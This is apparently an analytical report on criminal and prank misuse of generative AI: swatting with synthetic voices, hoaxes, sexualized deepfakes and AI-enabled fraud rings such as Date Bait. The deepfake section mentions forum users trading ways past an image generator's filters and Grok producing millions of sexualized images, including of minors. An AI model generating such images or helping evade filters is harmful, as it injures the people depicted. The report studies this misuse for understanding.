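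He was hard to stop. WIRED's *YouTube, Discord, and Lord of the Rings Led Police to a Teen* draws on court records and on separate records about the work of Brad Dennis, a private investigator acting for streamers whom swatters had targeted:

- In April 2022 the FBI interviewed Filion's father at home. The same day, the owner of a swatting channel joked on Telegram that someone had reported him to the bureau.
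- In December 2022 Dennis posed as a customer, recorded his own network traffic during the chat, and so obtained an internet address and a username, which he passed to the FBI.
- In the spring of 2023 the FBI subpoenaed Discord and Google. Their records tied accounts on both services to one home internet connection in Lancaster.
- On July 15, 2023, agents searched the house and took his phones and computers.
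- On January 18, 2024, police arrested him.

After Vice's article appeared, Torswats deleted the recordings and promised to stop for at least a month. On May 12, 2023, Filion threatened to shoot everyone at a mosque in Sanford, Florida. The charges also cover a period of calls that continued for almost six months after the search of his home. He pleaded guilty in November 2024 to making four threats. On February 11, 2025, the judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. The Justice Department's *United States v. Filion* (2025) explains that prosecutors could not charge every call because there were so many.

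Filion is the clearest example of progression among the hoaxers because one identifiable person moved from level 1, a lone act, to level 3, a service for sale. AI's role is less clear than the synthetic voice suggests. Vice could not tell whether the voice came from an AI tool or older speech software. WIRED's account of the arrest records includes a search for "Text to speech for phone call", which could refer to either. The AI Incident Database still has an entry on Torswats.

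Filion was also swatting before he is known to have used the software, and he opened his business months before ElevenLabs released its cloning tool. In April 2023 he posted a call that he described as one of his first in his own voice "in a long time". The synthetic voice hid his identity and, as Vice argued, made it easier to place many calls, but it did not turn him from a prankster into a seller. His history shows that nuisance callers can become commercial ones, though it is weak evidence that AI pranks cause that change.

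### Standing groups and robot voices

Some swatters were organized before voice cloning became easy. The U.S. Secret Service (2025) describes an online community, founded and led by a Romanian citizen named Szabo, that began making bomb threats and swatting calls in late 2020, two years before the celebrity clips. Another group, Purgatory, coordinated and planned on Telegram and Instagram, according to the Justice Department's *Virginia Man Pleads Guilty to Federal Swatting Charges*. One of its creators, Evan Strauss, admitted conspiracy, cyberstalking and making threats.

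In August 2026 the FBI warned that swatters had shifted from private enemies toward schools, hospitals, government offices and other public buildings, and that recent calls were part of a larger coordinated effort. The warning does not mention AI, but it tells the public to be suspicious of callers who use internet phone numbers, mispronounce local names or seem to be reading from a script. *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting*, from APCO International, an association of emergency-call staff, lists synthetic audio among evolving techniques, along with faked caller IDs and internet calling.

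On June 3, 2026, seven Vermont schools received bomb threats that used the same script and a garbled, AI-generated voice. Several sent their pupils home. Jennifer Morrison, the state's public safety commissioner, told VTDigger (2026) and other reporters that it was "incredibly likely" that a single person or party was behind all the calls, and that many such hoaxes are automated and made in bulk. One person with a script and some software could call seven schools in a morning, so the number of schools does not show that a team was involved.

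Vermont had a worse wave in 2023, when simultaneous hoax calls put 20 school districts into lockdown. David Riedman, who created a database of American school shootings, started tracking swatting after that wave and counted 728 incidents in the 2023–24 school year. He wrote in 2025 that the number then leveled off after police arrested several serial swatters, leaving "a few swatting calls per week". If those arrests caused the change, a few callers must have made many of the calls. Riedman has since stopped counting, so his figures can't show how better voice software affected the number of calls in 2026.

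### Whether the pranks stopped

The table sorts the AI hoaxes into the four levels. "Unknown" means no public information shows how many people were involved or how they were connected.

| Date | Hoax | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Celebrity voice clones | 2 | Many anonymous users, one forum, no sign of direction |
| May 2023 | Pentagon explosion image | Unknown | Maker never publicly identified |
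| 2022–2024 | Torswats | 3 | Advertised fees and a guilty plea |
| 2024 | Maryland principal's voice | 1 | Police accused one man |
| October 2025 | Dutch intruder videos | Probably 2 | Dozens of call-outs during a craze |
| October 2025 | False Florida burglary | Probably 1 | One invented intruder, no sign of a group |
| January 2026 | South African school fire | Unknown | Maker not named |
| April 2026 | Daejeon wolf | Unknown | Maker not named |
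| June 2026 | Vermont bomb threats | Unknown | Probably one source, which could be a person or a group |
| August 2026 | Singapore crocodile | 1 | One man accused |
| August 2026 | Maryland home invasion | 1 | One woman paying |
| August 2026 | Cat in the Hat killer | Probably 2 | A wave of pictures and videos on one joke |
| November 2026 | Michigan bridge | Unknown | Maker not named |

None of the 13 hoaxes is known to be the work of a standing group with divided roles. The only one at level 3 is also one of the oldest, and the clearest cases from August 2026 are as amateurish as any from 2023. A group could be behind one or two of the hoaxes whose perpetrators are unknown, and the Vermont hoax is the likeliest candidate.

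In Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026, four of the 108 new entries, judging by their titles, involve fakes with no obvious political or financial aim. They are the Dutch intruder, fake footage of the Louvre robbery, a missing Boy Scout called Eric Langford who seems to have been made up, and pictures of the television presenter Kate Garraway with a fictitious partner. The roundup for May to July 2026 also has four, out of 148: the Florida burglar, the wolf, the school fire and a poster falsely announcing the death of the Indian actor Doddanna. A looser reading of the titles would add one or two to each batch. On the stricter count, pranks make up about 3% of new entries, compared with 18% for fraud in the later batch.

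That small share reflects what reaches the database more than how often people play pranks. The database records dozens of Dutch call-outs as a single entry. The Vermont threats closed schools and fell within the later roundup's three months, but they do not appear in any of its 148 titles. Police were still answering calls about crocodiles and collapsed bridges in the second half of 2026. Paid and organized hoaxing has not replaced the amateur kind.

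## Sexualized images, from classmates to paid services

Fake sexual images of real people can circulate for years, whereas people fooled by a hoax usually learn the truth within hours. Teenagers with no organization behind them have made many of these images. Businesses have sold tools for making them since at least 2023, so amateur and commercial misuse developed over the same period.

### The Taylor Swift images

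In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. The company then blocked searches for Swift's name for a couple of days.

The news site 404 Media traced images to a Telegram group whose members swapped ways of getting past the filters on a free Microsoft image generator. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, traced some to the message board 4chan, where users had made a game of beating such filters. Both accounts can be right, since images move freely between such forums. Like the 4chan users who had cloned celebrities' voices a year earlier, members of these groups shared tips and treated the activity as a pastime. There is no sign that anyone assigned roles or took payment, so the episode is at level 2 despite its enormous reach.

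### School cases

Teenagers were already doing the same to their classmates. In 2023, more than 20 schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain, received sexual images of themselves that other young people had generated from their social media photos. Some faced blackmail. A youth court later convicted 15 minors and gave them probation and education measures, according to Jarvis's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, an investigation for the British research group Centre for Information Resilience.

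South Korea had a much larger wave in 2024, affecting more than 500 schools and universities. Participants gathered in Telegram groups, some of which rewarded members for recruiting others. Most of the people police arrested were teenagers.

Atherton's latest winter and summer AIID roundups include at least nine school cases from 2025 and 2026. Selling finished images counts as level 3 here because the buyers are paying for a service.

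| Incident date | Place | What the entry describes | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Bucks County, Pennsylvania | Sexualized fakes of middle school students | Unknown |
| March 2025 | Cascade, Iowa | Fakes of high school students, made with AI apps | Unknown |
| April 2025 | Johor, Malaysia | A teenager accused of making and selling images of schoolmates and former pupils | 3 |
| August 2025 | Louisiana | Fake nudes of middle school students in circulation | Unknown |
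| October 2025 | Goffstown, New Hampshire | Fakes of middle school students, made with a mobile app | Unknown |
| November 2025 | Zacatecas, Mexico | Images of at least 400 minors, reportedly sold online | 3, sellers not named |
| February 2026 | Lake Zurich, Illinois | Explicit fakes of high school students in circulation | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Tasmania, Australia | Students accused of making images of female classmates | 1 or 2 |
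| April 2026 | Jasper County, Texas | One student accused of posting a classmate's image on Snapchat | 1 |

The Zacatecas case has by far the most victims, but one pupil with an app and access to classmates' profile pictures could have made all the images. Selling them went beyond a cruel joke, but the entry's title doesn't show whether the seller started out making images for fun.

In January 2026, at the height of a scandal over the chatbot Grok, the editors added five school cases that had taken place between October 2024 and October 2025. They had probably gone looking for cases related to the scandal.

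In late 2025 somebody tried to extort money from a British secondary school using AI-generated abuse images of its pupils. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports child sexual abuse material, classified 150 of the images as illegal and stored their digital fingerprints so that platforms could recognize copies. It did not think the case was isolated. Nobody has publicly identified the extortionist, so the level of organization is unknown, but demanding money from an institution is a different kind of act from humiliating a classmate.

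Jarvis notes that British reports of AI-generated child abuse material more than doubled in 2025, from 199 to 426, and that 97% of the victims were girls. The rise could come from an increase in images or from more teachers and parents learning where to report them.

### Grok, December 2025 and January 2026

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that alters photographs at users' request and posts the results publicly. On December 29, 2025, according to Newswav, X introduced a feature for editing real photographs, and people began using it to digitally undress strangers. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply.

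Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. These counts come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation that used data from an analytics company. Some victims were actresses or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users.

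The journalists and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexualized. CCDH used a broader definition.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images Grok made | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
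| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Sexualized share | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The journalists ran the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to classify its sample and found 12,995 sexualized images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its count included images of people in underwear or swimwear, so a picture like Musk's own would qualify. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented.

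The lower figure is therefore safer to quote. The *Times*'s separate estimate, also in the millions, is useful because CCDH and Musk are opponents. He sued the organization in 2023 over its research on X, and his appeal against the dismissal was still pending in January 2026.

CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children rests on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. Even 19,000 such images in eleven days on one website would be dreadful.

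On January 6, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the sexualized images. Two days later, X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, which cut the number of images sharply. The following week it announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Grok then stopped responding to most bikini requests, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI and X did not answer the *Times*'s questions.

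Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and X blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app was still undressing real people after X's block. At the end of January, according to Atherton, users asked Grok to "unredact" photographs of women and children from the Jeffrey Epstein files, and it reportedly generated images in response. In another entry, from April, a Pennsylvania man is accused of using Grok to make child abuse material.

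The Grok users fit level 2 even better than the Swift forums do. They didn't need a group, because each public reply from Grok showed other users what to ask for.

### Apps and bots that sell "nudes"

"Nudify" services, which alter ordinary photographs so that the people in them appear naked, were in business before the Swift images made headlines. In November 2023 the investigative journalism group Bellingcat exposed a Californian company that charged for a service capable of making such images. The payment company Stripe bans adult material, and Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) describes how the firm therefore sent customers through a website posing as a remote-hiring network. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) reports that another leading service disguised its sales as gaming content on G2A, a large video game marketplace. G2A suspended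 the sellers and referred accounts to the authorities.

Much of the trade takes place on Telegram, where automated programs called bots sell these services. In 2024 WIRED found at least 50 bots that claimed to make explicit images or videos, with a combined total of more than 4 million monthly users displayed. That total counts a person once for each bot they use.

Jarvis spent two weeks in June 2026 studying the public parts of these bots. A new customer typically gets a few free credits, then earns more by returning each day or recruiting friends. Customers pay with Telegram's in-app currency, with cryptocurrency or through an outside payment page. Some bots had numbered names, apparently because operators replace each one that Telegram removes. The bot may be only the part customers see, with the software, customer balances and image generator kept elsewhere. Jarvis considers it plausible,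 but not proven, that some operators are resellers who pass each request to a larger supplier.

A bot backed by a resale business is at level 3, and some of its customers are at level 1. As with Torswats, reports about those customers might not mention the seller.

### OpenDream

OpenDream began in early 2023 as a free art generator and introduced prices that July. By December it was selling plans that allowed sexual prompts, and archived copies of its public gallery from that month include child abuse material and fake sexual images of celebrities. The material stayed up for at least half a year and appeared in Google and Bing image searches, according to Bellingcat's *OpenDream Claims to be an AI Art Platform* (2024).

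A director of the Singapore company named as OpenDream's owner appears to have advertised the site for sale on Facebook. According to the posts, the site earned $2,000 to $3,000 a month, including $800 to $1,000 from advertising, and had 310 paying users. Excluding advertising, that is only about $4 to $6 a month per paying user. The asking price rose from $30,000 in October 2023 to $50,000 in April 2024.

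Bellingcat linked OpenDream's staff to a gambling-review business whose team was already together in 2022. OpenDream's staff included a product manager, a content writer and moderators, which looks like level 4. But these roles were for running a website, and Bellingcat could not establish how much the people behind the site knew about the illegal images.

OpenDream lost its income before it faced any known legal action. Its Stripe checkout stopped working in late July 2024, and Google closed its advertising account after Bellingcat made inquiries. The site went down for a day in September and came back without the illegal images, though it still offered private generation with sexual prompts. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, thought operators like these would respond to pressure on revenue because they are "people looking to make money."

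The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1335* dates the first of this material to December 2023, but the editors added the entry only in January 2026, also during the Grok scandal.

### Microsoft against Storm-2139

The best-documented paid network sold access to somebody else's image generator. In July 2024, Microsoft (2025) recounts, the company discovered people using stolen access keys to reach several AI services. One was Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. It named the group Storm-2139, and Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) sorts the people involved into three roles:

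- Creators wrote the software that made the abuse possible.
- Providers adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several levels of price and service.
- Users generated the images, often sexual ones of celebrities.

The keys belonged to paying Microsoft customers who had left them exposed online. The theft was part of a wider trade in stolen model access that hackers also use. Microsoft estimates that the stolen keys were used to make thousands of abusive images.

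Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. A judge let it seize a website central to the operation, and the case became public in January 2025. Members of the network started blaming one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members emailed those lawyers with tips. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to sue again.

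Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses seven more people of being users. Four allegedly made abusive images, while the other three gained access but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. That mix would be unusual for a group organized around sexual images, and it suggests that the providers sold cheap access to AI, with abusive images as one popular use.

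Microsoft also had a legal reason to portray Storm-2139 as a single organization, because one of its claims is under the federal racketeering law, which requires an "enterprise". The roles could equally describe a loose market in which programmers publish tools, others adapt them and customers come and go. If Microsoft's account is right, Level 3 is certain, but Level 4 would require evidence that the creators and providers worked as a team, such as shared earnings or orders from a leader.

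In March 2025 Microsoft sent criminal referrals to the Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. There is no public sign of a final judgment or an arrest. The docket listing at Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) shows neither, and Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* credits the case only with seizing domains and cutting off revenue. The same page reports that two of the company's phishing cases led to arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. The lawsuit clearly disrupted the network, but there is little evidence beyond the members' quarrels for Microsoft's claim that it was also a powerful deterrent.

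### Why one product decision outweighed the sellers

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes before it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At CCDH's estimated rate of 190 sexualized images a minute, Grok generated more than that many images in under four hours. Videos take more work to make than still images, so comparing the counts understates the forum's output, but the gap is still very large.

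Private services may produce far more sexual images than anyone can count. If each of the 4 million monthly users that the Telegram bots display made one image, their monthly output would rival Grok's. Atherton also lists a November 2025 leak in which an AI platform called Secret Desires reportedly exposed nearly two million sensitive images. There is too little evidence to claim that Grok made more sexual images than the whole underground trade.

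No seller has matched the speed of the change. Nudify operators have to find customers through referrals, hide their payments and replace their shopfronts. X already had the audience. It made the tool free, attached it to photographs people had already posted and published the results, while its owner joined the craze. The counts don't distinguish the effect of the feature from that of Musk's post, but both were choices made inside one company, as was the decision to charge for the tool, which brought the numbers down within days. Jarvis adds that much of the Grok abuse used nearly identical phrases, which X could have blocked without preventing legitimate image-making.

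General growth best describes the misuse of AI to make sexualized images, though the growth has come in jumps when a product made the images easier to produce. Pupils were making them in 2023 and still were in April 2026. Paid services also existed at both ends of that period, and neither kind of misuse has displaced the other.

There is little evidence that people progressed from unpaid misuse to selling. The Johor and Zacatecas cases come closest, but neither seller is known to have started with unpaid misuse. Influence seems to run mostly the other way, from level 3 sellers to the lone teenagers who use their apps. Adoption of AI by existing businesses explains part of the supply, since OpenDream's staff had a web business before they had an image generator. Changes in how incidents are recorded account for the January 2026 cluster of school cases and may explain some of the rise in British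 reports.

The Grok episode also shifted the mix of misuse away from organized groups by adding a huge number of uncoordinated users at once. This shift barely shows in incident counts because Grok's millions of images share one main entry in the AIID.

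## Deepfake and voice-clone fraud

Fraud takes more people than a hoax or a faked nude, because somebody has to receive the stolen money and move it on before a bank can freeze it. If established groups have started using generative AI, they should be easiest to find in fraud cases.

### A phone call in 2019 and a video call in 2024

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from a man who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a supplier in Hungary within the hour. The British executive recognized his boss's slight German accent and paid, and the money went on to Mexico and then elsewhere. The callers rang again to claim they had refunded the payment, and a third time to ask for another. The executive grew suspicious because no refund had arrived and the last call came from an Austrian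 number. This account comes from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which inferred that the callers had cloned the voice with commercial software. No recording has become public.

Based on the dates known so far, thieves were using voice cloning nearly four years before 4chan users began cloning celebrities' voices for fun. This doesn't fit well with the idea that misuse starts with pranks and grows into crime.

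The engineering firm Arup lost about a hundred times as much in January 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the firm's finance chief in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, who all looked and sounded right. The employee sent HK$200 million, about $25 million, to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers. Everyone else on the call was fake, and Hong Kong police thought the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage of the real people.

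The police explained how the Arup fraud worked but named no one, so its level of organization is unknown, as it is for the energy firm. The five bank accounts and several fake colleagues suggest a team, but one person could have rented accounts from money mules, people who lend their bank details for a fee, and played a prepared video.

### Advertisements with familiar faces

Far more people encounter AI fraud as an advertisement. Atherton describes the usual sequence, in which a politician, presenter or business leader appears to endorse an investment, a social network carries the clip to a large audience, and anyone who responds is led step by step to transfer money. The 5,000 victims of the Swedish advertisements in the AIID's winter batch lost 500 million kronor, or roughly $50 million, an average of about $10,000 each. The total is twice what Arup lost.

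The people shown in these deepfakes are usually local. Atherton lists a "miracle" cream that a well-known Albanian emergency physician seemed to recommend, and a London hospital trust's warning about fake clinicians endorsing weight-loss patches. Victims may lose money and put off real treatment.

Mass advertising and targeted corporate fraud were running at the same time by January 2024, so the cases do not form a climb from one phone call in 2019, through one elaborate video call in 2024, to mass advertising in 2025. A Croatian case that misused the footballer Luka Modrić dates from 2023, although the evidence entered the database only in 2026, after a search of Balkan news sources. An Ottawa couple lost CA$177,023 to a purported deepfake of Elon Musk in an incident dated October 2023. In January 2024, the same month as the Arup theft, a fake Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire,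 was promoting a cryptocurrency platform called "Quantum AI" on Facebook.

Judging by their titles, 27 of the 108 winter entries describe a scam or a fraudulent promotion, but only two of those titles refer to the advertisers. One mentions a ring and the other a Ukrainian national who reportedly faked Malta's prime minister. The same template appeared in Thailand, Greece and Montenegro, which could mean one network, a kit sold to many customers, or a lot of copying.

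How the advertisements reach people is easier to document. One AIID entry covers Meta's automated advertising and targeting systems, which reportedly enabled large-scale fraud. In November 2025, Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta had projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue from advertisements for scams and banned goods. A fraudster who can buy targeting from Meta doesn't need an accomplice to find victims, so the platform fills one of the roles in an organized fraud operation.

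Some advertisements lead to a call center. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, describes an investment fraud in which agents trained in AI-driven persuasion took $35 million from more than 6,000 people, an average of less than $6,000 each. A call center with trained agents is level 4 because it is a standing group with divided roles. Surfshark also counts 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025, compared with 150 in all of 2024. Stanford's count of the AIID found only 362 AI incidents of every kind in all of 2025, so Surfshark is evidently counting something broader, and the two series can't be combined.

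### Inside a fake dating agency

Scam compounds are sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups run online fraud at scale, often using workers who were lured there by traffickers and cannot leave. An August 2024 AIID entry describes a South Korean ring that allegedly used deepfake identities to traffic people into Cambodian scam operations. This alleged use of AI was to recruit workers, so the scams' victims would not have seen it. Another entry, from the summer 2026 batch, concerns a platform that served scammers.

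OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how scammers do this work. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, and one customer using its models through the programming interface (API), for running a romance scam against Indonesian men. It named the operation Date Bait and judged that the scam very likely came from Cambodia.

| Step | What the scammers did | What AI did |
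|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Bought social media ads for "Klub Romantis", a fake dating and escort service, aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining | Wrote the text and drew the logo |
| Landing page | Sent people who clicked to a flirtatious "receptionist", who offered a menu of women and passed them to Telegram with a tracking link and promo code | Held the whole conversation, as a chatbot |
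| Chat floor | Steered targets to fake dating platforms, where a "mentor" pressed them to complete paid "missions" | Drafted and translated staff messages, sent some automatically, and invented news of other clients winning prizes |
| Money | Collected bank transfers and digital wallet payments for a "VIP card" or a hotel deposit, then tried for one large final payment, the "kill" | Helped word the demands; OpenAI describes no AI in moving the money |
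| Back office | Tracked each victim, the assigned staff and the estimated "kill" value | Wrote daily reports, analyzed accounts and translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers |

The operation had departments called Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team. This places it at level 4, based on the group's own paperwork, which is usually better evidence than a reporter who has met only the victim can offer. Some users also identified themselves as scammers, including one who gave that as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

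AI was used in almost every step except the last transfer, and the steps were still those of an ordinary sales office. OpenAI reported that the targeted advertisements appeared to be a key driver of engagement, and found that AI-written material alone was not decisive in any of the scams and influence operations it described that month.

The sums are less certain than the roles. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. One letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it is about $1,200 at recent exchange rates, so OpenAI seems to have misplaced the decimal point. Date Bait is the best-documented organization in the record, and it made many small thefts. At $5,000 a day, it would need more than 13 years to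 match the $25 million Arup theft, whose perpetrators remain unidentified.

### Lawyers, golfers and fake police

OpenAI reported a second Cambodian operation, False Witness, that went after people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms, impersonated real attorneys, and built a website that posed as the FBI's complaint center. They told targets that they worked under International Criminal Court supervision and would charge nothing until the money came back. Then they asked for a 15% "service fee", a deposit to activate an account, or a consultation fee, payable in cryptocurrency.

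The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, sometimes asking it to sound like a lawyer or to write in "American English". They also used it to make a New York State Bar membership card and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. The FBI had warned about fake law firms of this kind in August 2025.

Date Bait and False Witness belong to a series of cases that OpenAI has published since February 2025. The first was a Cambodian romance scam that found American men, many in their forties and in medical jobs, by replying to their posts about golf. The June 2025 case, described in OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), was a job scam that offered high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. Its messages were in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. Few scam centers can have had staff fluent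 in all six, so AI helped by making the same scam possible in countries whose languages the workers did not speak.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) compared scam networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most were fitting AI into scams they already knew how to run. One Cambodian group staged whole WhatsApp conversations between an "investment expert" and several "investors" of varying confidence, and translated them from Chinese in a single block. A center in Myanmar used ChatGPT to write fraudulent messages, draw up schedules, and assign desks and dormitory places, which suggests an organized operation rather than a lone swindler or a group of friends.

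The scam cases OpenAI found ranged from lone actors to lasting operations that it linked to crime groups, so level 1 and level 4 scammers were using the same chatbot at the same time. The company also estimates that people use ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, though one scammer's prompt can produce a message for thousands of phones.

The most recent case makes it harder to classify groups by the kind of fraud they commit. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on July 31, 2026, describes a single Cambodian operation that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Victims of the four scams would file different kinds of complaint, so a police analyst might reasonably attribute them to separate gangs.

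These reports can't show when the compounds began using AI. The sequence starts in February 2025 because that is when OpenAI first published a scam case. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding that its product only makes old scams faster. Still, its conclusion fits the details it published, since translating messages and allocating desks are routine office tasks that software often handles.

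### The FBI's $893 million

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints labeled "AI Related" for 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. These were 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the complaint center received and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Internet-enabled fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, and AI-related losses would be about 5% of that even if all of them came from such fraud.

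The label applies when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", and it does not require evidence that the criminal used AI. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add such labels. A victim who put money into a fake "AI trading bot" would qualify even if the scheme used no AI. Platforms like Quantum AI use the term to attract victims.

Sixty-three AI-related complaints about copyright and counterfeiting account for $10.1 million in losses, more than a third of all losses in the intellectual property category. Some of these complaints may be disputes about what AI systems copied rather than fraud.

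The label also leaves out victims who never realized AI was involved, and scammers try to hide their use of it. OpenAI found Cambodian groups telling ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, which many readers now take as a sign of AI writing.

The crime types show where the AI-related money went. The figures below come from the FBI's tables, with the percentages calculated from them.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
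|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance, including fake family emergencies | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The FBI's full list of types adds up to only 13,496 AI-related complaints and about $799 million, so the shares are approximate and probably a little low.

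Investment scams make up 71% of all AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to divert company payments, as in the Arup theft, produced just 135 AI-related complaints in a year. The combined losses in those complaints were only slightly higher than Arup's alone. Scams that use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, probably the AI scams people hear about most, cost reported victims a little over $5 million.

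AI-related investment complaints averaged about $145,000 in losses, compared with $117,000 for other investment complaints. For romance scams, the AI-related average was lower, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 for the rest. If AI reliably helped criminals take more from each victim, AI-related losses should be higher in both categories. The higher investment average may also arise because people who lose a great deal write longer complaints, with more chances to mention AI.

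The FBI draws a firmer conclusion than its numbers support. It compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and infers that many victims do not realize how much AI may be involved. That is surely true of some victims, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers used little AI, and the complaints don't show which explanation is right.

Larger published totals add less evidence than they seem to. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for 2025, out of a "true" cost of $148.2 billion. Both figures, like the federation's cryptocurrency estimate, are about seven times the FBI's corresponding figures. The $6.3 billion therefore seems to be the FBI's AI figure scaled up for under-reporting, along with any mislabeled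 complaints it includes.

The worldwide estimate that INTERPOL cites in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* covers all financial fraud, whatever tools the criminals used. *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), an entry on the OECD's monitor, records the FBI's $893 million and £1.28 billion of fraud in Britain as a single incident.

### A study of 167 cases

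*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026), a journal article, examines 167 documented cases from around the world between 2019 and 2025. It relies on routine activities theory, a long-standing idea in criminology that crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target that nobody capable is guarding. Cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative tools became widely available. Companies bore most of the losses at first, but both victims and losses shifted toward individuals over time.

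That shift matches the change in recorded cases, from the energy firm to the Swedish investors. A plausible reason is that cloning a voice once took so much skill that only companies were worth targeting, until apps made it easy enough to use against pensioners with savings. The reporting may exaggerate the pattern, because a cloned chief executive was news in 2019, while individuals cheated by less novel methods that year would not have made the papers.

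The article also concludes that targeted regulation can reduce exposure to AI-enabled fraud, citing China as an example. But publicly documented cases are a weak basis for comparing countries, because a country with fewer of them may have less fraud or may publish fewer of its cases. The sample's 167 cases are also spread over seven years and many countries, so any one country will have few.

It is mainly useful here for timing, because the post-2022 rise appears in a set of cases that researchers assembled separately from the FBI's complaints. However, the shift toward individual victims does not show whether gangs or lone swindlers were responsible, since either could move from targeting companies to targeting pensioners.

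### "A default business model"

In a February 2026 discussion of the winter entries, Atherton claimed that deepfake-enabled fraud "is now a default business model". He described the fake clips as the front end of "an industrial fraud stack", in which criminals produce variants cheaply, see which draw clicks, and send the people who respond into the same payment funnels. His evidence is that similar advertisements in many countries lead to similar demands.

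Date Bait supports the industrial part of that description, since it had tracking links, promo codes and daily reports estimating how much more each victim could be made to pay. The word "default" is harder to defend because it implies that most fraudsters now work this way, and the database can't show that when it collects only cases involving AI. In the FBI's records, which also include fraud without AI, 6% of investment complaints mention AI. The true share could be several times higher and still be a minority. Atherton's phrase fairly summarizes the advertisements he catalogs, but it overstates what anyone knows about fraud as a whole.

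Chatbots did not create the scam-compound industry, which was already large before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cambodia banned online gambling in 2019, the pandemic then kept gamblers away from its casinos, and criminal groups began using some of the buildings for scams. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the UN human rights office estimated that gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online frauds.

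The FBI's yearly totals for all internet crime agree.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
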